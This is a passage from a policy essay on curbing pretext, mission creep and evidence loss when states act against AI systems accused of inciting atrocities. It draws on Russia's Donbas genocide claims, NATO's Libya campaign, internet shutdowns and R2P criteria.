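Russian officials began accusing Ukraine of genocide in 2014, when war broke out in the eastern region of Donbas between Ukrainian troops and forces linked to two self-declared republics. On February 24, 2022, the morning Russia invaded, President Vladimir Putin said the purpose was to protect people who had suffered "abuse and genocide by the Kiev regime for eight years".

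The available figures did not indicate an emergency. UN human rights monitors recorded 25 civilian deaths from the conflict in 2021, counting both sides of the front line, compared with more than 2,000 in 2014. Genocide does not require a minimum number of victims, but the monitors had been in Ukraine throughout the conflict and had not reported a campaign to destroy the country's Russian speakers.

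Ukraine sued Russia two days after the invasion began. The International Court of Justice (2022) noted in its order that March that it had no evidence for Russia's accusation of genocide. Russia had sent the Court a document arguing that its legal justification was self-defence, and that Putin's remarks about genocide did not invoke the Genocide Convention. So Russia could use the accusation to justify the war in public without having to prove it to the judges.

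In *Allegations of Genocide under the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment* (2024), the International Court of Justice declined jurisdiction over Russia's invasion of Ukraine because even a false accusation of genocide, made in bad faith, would not in itself breach the Convention. A state that uses unlawful force on such a pretext breaks the rules on force, which the Convention does not contain. The Court also confirmed that the duty to prevent genocide does not excuse breaches of other rules. This rejects the legal argument behind a pretext, but the Court still cannot punish the pretext under this treaty.

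The Court agreed to decide one question, whether there is credible evidence that Ukraine committed genocide in Donbas, and Ukraine wants a declaration that there is none. In December 2025, by eleven votes to four, the judges also admitted eight Russian counter-claims, which accuse Ukraine of committing genocide, inciting it and failing to prevent it. Donets, Bezhanishvili and colleagues (2026), in *ICJ's Recent Order in Ukraine v Russia Genocide Case*, object that Russia can now accuse Ukraine of breaching the Convention while Ukraine can no longer make such claims against Russia. They work for an organisation that litigates over the invasion. Their partners at Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic argue in *Clinic and partners publish new brief* that the order helps Russia punish its victim. The majority reasoned more narrowly that both sides were relying on the same treaty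 and events, and it did not decide whether any of the accusations were true.

Ukrinform's *Genocide case* gives the next filing deadlines as December 7, 2026 for Ukraine and December 7, 2027 for Russia. A judgment is therefore unlikely before 2028, about six years after the invasion began.

An accusation about an AI system could be easier to fake than one about a massacre, which leaves graves and survivors. A government could open an account under a false name, tell a model to write calls for killing, and present the results as its neighbour's work. Exposing the deception would require account records or server logs, which the company or the host state would have to provide.

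### Libya: from protecting civilians to a change of government

In 2011, Muammar Gaddafi's forces were advancing on rebel-held Benghazi, and he had promised no mercy to those who resisted. On March 17, the UN Security Council authorised "all necessary measures" to protect Libyan civilians. Ten members voted in favour, and Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained. The resolution ruled out a foreign occupation and did not mention removing Gaddafi. Air strikes began two days later and stopped the advance.

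The campaign continued for more than seven months. In April, Barack Obama, David Cameron and Nicolas Sarkozy wrote in a joint article that their mandate was not to remove Gaddafi by force, but that NATO had to continue its operations as long as he was in power. France airdropped weapons to the rebels. The rebels took Tripoli in August and killed Gaddafi in October, after NATO aircraft struck his convoy.

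The governments that intervened had a serious defence. Gaddafi's forces kept shelling the city of Misrata for months, and he never met NATO's demands to stop attacking civilians, pull his troops back and let aid in. If Gaddafi's government was itself the threat, protecting people might require weakening it until it fell. Ivo Daalder and James Stavridis, then the US ambassador to NATO and the alliance's top commander, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2012 that the operation was a model intervention.

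A committee of the British parliament disagreed in 2016. It found that the coalition had made Benghazi safe within 24 hours, and that a limited intervention had then drifted into a policy of regime change. It also doubted that Gaddafi would have ordered a massacre there. The continued attacks on Misrata were a good reason to continue after the first day, but they don't explain why the intervening governments gave so little support to an African Union peace plan, which Gaddafi accepted in April and the rebels rejected because it left him in power. The governments that abstained had not agreed to regime change either.

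NATO also used the mandate against broadcasts. On July 30, 2011, its aircraft bombed the satellite dishes of Libyan state television in Tripoli. NATO argued that Gaddafi was using the channel to intimidate Libyans and incite violence against them, so silencing it would protect civilians. The channel stayed on air, but the broadcaster reported that three of its staff had died, and the head of UNESCO condemned the strike.

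In Bosnia, outsiders took only months to extend their power over dangerous media to unfair journalism, and they did so in public. Mission creep in a cyber operation would be harder to see. A state that enters a server to stop calls for a massacre may also find the operator's contacts, plans and private messages. The state would be tempted to stay and collect intelligence, or to start blocking posts that merely support the side it opposes.

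### Shutdowns and speech laws

Governments already cut people off from the internet on a large scale. Rosson and Anthonio (2026), in *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*, counted at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 the year before and the highest number on record. Myanmar had 95 and India 65. Conflict was the most common trigger, with 125 shutdowns, and 70 coincided with grave abuses such as killings or torture in the same area. Their organisation, Access Now, campaigns against shutdowns. The count includes blocks on single platforms as well as national blackouts, so it is a better guide to how often governments restrict access than to how many people they cut off.

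The total does not show how many governments gave hate speech as their reason. Mishra (2026) reports a UNESCO warning that shutdowns are increasingly common during protests, elections and crises. Some governments do cite hatred or incitement, and sometimes the danger is real. Sri Lanka blocked Facebook and WhatsApp in March 2018 while mobs were attacking Muslims. Ethiopia cut the internet for about three weeks in mid-2020, when the killing of the singer Hachalu Hundessa set off deadly unrest. But studies give little reason to think that shutdowns reduce violence, and shutdowns can hide it. In January 2025, the army in Myanmar cut phone and internet services in the township of Tamu. An aid worker described people there running to underground shelters whenever the signal dropped, because they had learned that an air strike would follow.

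Rosson and Anthonio also counted 18 shutdowns imposed from outside the affected country or territory. Most hit people already living through conflict or occupation, in places such as Ukraine, Yemen and the Palestinian territories. In another case, a shutdown in Cameroon disrupted connections in the neighbouring Central African Republic. A state that disables infrastructure abroad could likewise disrupt connections in a country it is not targeting.

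Laws against hatred can be abused too, even where hatred is undoubtedly dangerous. In January 2010, the Rwandan opposition leader Victoire Ingabire said at Kigali's genocide memorial that the country should also remember Hutu victims of crimes against humanity. Rwandan courts convicted her of minimising the genocide and of conspiring against the government, and in 2013 the Supreme Court sentenced her to 15 years in prison. In 2017, the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights ruled that punishing her for her remarks had violated her freedom of expression.

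A government could use an international power against its exiled critics. It might accuse a dissident abroad of running an incitement campaign, then ask a company to identify the dissident or the host state to arrest them. This is plausible because governments in Latin America routinely use vague computer crime laws to jail journalists and opponents, according to Derechos Digitales and Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Joint Comments on the Draft Policy on Cyber Enabled Crimes* (2025). The two groups asked the International Criminal Court's prosecutor to help national investigators only when this would advance a case within the court's remit, with limits on time and data. They also wanted cooperation to end if there was a credible risk of abuse. Companies and host states could apply the same conditions to requests about AI systems.

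Repressive governments can cut the internet or jail critics without a new international rule. But such a rule could make it easier for them to get help from abroad and harder for other governments to condemn them.

### Silenced victims and lost evidence

People under attack often post the same images and words as their attackers. A video of an execution may be a boast by the killers or a warning from the victim's family, and software that detects the violence may not distinguish between the two. Dias (2023) argues in *Content and platform governance in times of crisis* that platforms' responses to crises have fallen disproportionately on marginalised communities.

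BSR, the non-profit that had earlier assessed Facebook in Myanmar, found that during the fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021, Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content, relative to the number of users. Meta had software to detect hostile speech in Arabic but none for Hebrew. Someone working for a contractor also mistakenly added the hashtag #AlAqsa, the name of a mosque in Jerusalem, to a blocklist after consulting a US sanctions list that included a militant group with a similar name.

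Removals also destroy evidence. In 2020, Human Rights Watch checked 5,396 posts, photographs and videos that its reports had cited as evidence of abuses since 2007, and found that 619, or 11%, were no longer online. The same year, the Syrian Archive, which preserves footage of the war in Syria, found that about a fifth of the nearly 1.75 million YouTube videos it had copied were no longer on the site. Users may have deleted some of this material themselves. Videos can be central to a prosecution. The International Criminal Court's 2017 arrest warrant for the Libyan commander Mahmoud al-Werfalli, over the killing of 33 people, relied heavily on seven videos of executions.

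Keeping a copy of removed material doesn't guarantee that investigators can use it. The Gambia asked a US court to make Facebook hand over material it had removed from Myanmar's military accounts. A magistrate judge ordered this in September 2021, but another judge reversed most of the order that December because a US privacy law protected the material.

Erasing an AI system could damage a prosecution more than deleting posts would, because the posts may survive on other people's phones, while a private machine may hold the only record of the operator's instructions. That record could also prove that the acting state had identified the wrong person.

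### Would powerful states ever be targets?

Powerful governments and their allies are unlikely to face this kind of intervention. A small African state could not switch off an American model as the US government switched off two of Anthropic's. At the UN debate on R2P in July 2026, Suriname's representative asked for responses based on the gravity of a situation "rather than … geopolitical considerations", according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect.

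Mark Kersten's *What the ICJ's ruling means for our understanding of genocide* (Justice in Conflict, 2026) makes a similar complaint about Gaza, arguing that a serious risk of genocide there has been obvious for years and that many states failed to act on it. Israel denies committing genocide, and the ICJ has not ruled on South Africa's case. But the duty to prevent genocide applies before a court rules, so governments that invoke it against a rival cannot excuse an ally on the grounds that the ICJ has not yet ruled.

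An intervention can be right even if enforcement is uneven. When armed men are about to attack a village, its residents have just as strong a claim to help when outsiders have failed to protect people elsewhere. If outsiders had to be perfectly consistent before they could intervene, they would never help anyone.

This reply works well for a single case with strong evidence, but less well for a permanent power that a few states control. If a government finds incitement only on its rivals' servers, outsiders have reason to doubt its evidence as well as its fairness. If it published the requests it turned down, with reasons, outsiders could more easily judge whether it was being selective. Letting any state at risk start the process would also help, although it would not give a weak state the means to act against a strong one.

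### The six criteria of 2001

The commission that coined the term "responsibility to protect" (R2P) in 2001 proposed six tests for military intervention. Governments left them out of the 2005 summit text, so the tests are not binding, but they are still the best-known attempt to limit the power to intervene.

| Criterion | What it asks | Risk it mainly addresses | Who could apply it | Does it work in a crisis? |
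|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just cause | Is large-scale killing or ethnic cleansing happening or likely? | Pretext | UN monitors or a court | Only if someone is already watching the country |
| Right intention | Is the main purpose to stop the suffering? | Pretext and mission creep | Other governments and later reviewers | Poorly, because motives often show only in later conduct |
| Last resort | Are there good grounds to think milder measures would fail? | Unnecessary intrusion | The acting state, with the company and host state able to contradict it | Yes, if it contacts both at once |
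| Proportional means | Is this the smallest and shortest measure that would work? | Mission creep and error | The acting state's lawyers and engineers | Yes |
| Reasonable prospects | Is it likely to help without making things worse? | Error | Technical experts and people who know the conflict | Often, as a rough estimate |
| Right authority | Has the Security Council approved it? | Pretext | The Council | Rarely, and a veto can stop it |

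Russia's claim about Donbas clearly fails the first and last tests. Libya is harder to judge, because both NATO's critics and its defenders can cite the commission. It wrote that overthrowing a government is not in itself a legitimate aim, but that disabling that government's capacity to harm its own people may be essential.

The tests also need to be scaled down for most measures against an AI system. A company should not have to wait for the Security Council before closing an account that is publishing death lists. But the question about prospects of success is especially useful for a state planning to enter a foreign server, because the operator may soon reload the model elsewhere.

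### Brazil's "responsibility while protecting"

Brazil abstained on the Libya resolution, and in November 2011 it proposed a way to keep interventions within their mandates. Under the proposal, called "responsibility while protecting", governments would have to exhaust peaceful means before using force, and then stay within the letter and spirit of their mandate. The Security Council would monitor how intervening states interpreted their mandate and hold them to account. Western governments worried that the proposal would limit their freedom to act, and Brazil soon stopped promoting it.

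The monitoring part of Brazil's proposal suits a crisis because it does not delay the start of an operation. To guard against mission creep, a state authorised to disable four servers could report every few days on what it had switched off and whether it had looked at anything else. However, Brazil assumed that the Council had given a mandate. A state that acts alone and in secret has nobody to report to, unless it agrees to answer to a regional organisation or an independent panel.

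### An independent finding of risk

Someone other than the acting state could decide whether the danger is real. The Framework of Analysis for Atrocity Crimes, published by the UN's genocide prevention office in 2014, lists 14 risk factors, including past abuses, weak institutions and the capacity to commit atrocities. Each factor has more specific indicators, and one of these is an increase in hate speech or propaganda against particular groups.

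The framework mainly guards against pretext. Anyone can use it, including a government looking for an excuse, so it matters a great deal who applies it. It produces no score and cannot predict the date of an attack. It is also used to assess countries rather than AI systems, so a finding that a minority is in danger would not show whether a particular AI system was adding to the danger, or who was running it. Establishing those facts would take a second, technical finding, probably with the company's help.

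A full assessment could take weeks, but the UN office could keep assessments of high-risk countries up to date and check new evidence against them within a day or two. At the July debate, a few states urged the office to speak out about atrocity risks and to share its early warnings consistently with UN members. The UN already had monitors in Donbas in 2022, so it could have told governments quickly that Russia's claim did not match the monitors' reports.

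### Narrow measures that leave the evidence intact

Suspending one account or locking an operator out of one server limits the harm from a mistake. The acting state, the company or the host can choose such a measure immediately, so this safeguard best fits a fast-moving crisis. It also makes mission creep easier to spot, because any move against a second target would need a new decision. But a suspension is only partly reversible, because restoring an aid group's chatbot does not help someone who needed it during the suspension to find a safe road.

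To avoid losing evidence, a company or host can copy the operator's instructions, the output and the access logs before disabling anything, and record who has handled the copy. Copying may take minutes on a rented cloud server, but longer on a private machine that nobody can reach physically. If lives depend on speed, the company or host can lock the system without erasing it, so that investigators can make the copy afterwards.

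Copying a chatbot's records also creates a risk, because they may include private conversations with thousands of people, some of them members of the threatened group. An independent custodian could keep the material sealed and release only what an investigation needs. Derechos Digitales and Electronic Frontier Foundation have asked the International Criminal Court's prosecutor for guidelines on preserving digital evidence, because online material disappears quickly.

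### Notice, expiry dates and later review

Notice lets the people affected point out errors. It also makes it riskier to act on a pretext, because the host state can respond with its own records. Telling the operator in advance would often defeat the purpose, but the acting state can notify the host state, or deposit its evidence with an independent body if it fears a leak. A deposit takes minutes and prevents the state from embellishing its case later. The operator should get notice as soon as the measure takes effect, because the acting state may have identified the wrong person.

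An expiry date means that a state must justify its intervention again if it wants to continue. The Libya resolution set no end date for the use of force, so the authority lasted until the Security Council voted to end it in October 2011. Any permanent member that wanted the campaign to continue could have vetoed an earlier end. With an expiry date, supporters of an operation have to win a new vote, but opponents can then stop a measure that is still saving lives. For an emergency suspension of an AI system, a limit of two or three days would leave time for a first check. The limit means little if officials renew it automatically, and the EU's ban on Russian broadcasters, which was introduced as temporary, is now in its fifth year.

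Review after an intervention can correct mistakes and discourage abuse, although it cannot protect anyone during the crisis. The UN's terrorism sanctions offer a partial model. The businessman Yassin Abdullah Kadi remained on the UN's own list after the court annulled his EU asset freeze in 2008. In 2009, the Security Council created an independent ombudsperson to review requests for removal. Since 2011, the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove someone has taken effect unless the sanctions committee unanimously rejects it or a member refers the case to the Council. The UN removed Kadi in 2012, eleven years after listing him.

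A reviewer of action against an AI system would have to work much faster and would need access to secret evidence. It should also be able to order compensation, because a declaration that the action was unlawful does little for a hosting company that has lost customers over a false accusation. Having to pay for mistakes also gives a government more reason to check that it has the right address before it acts.
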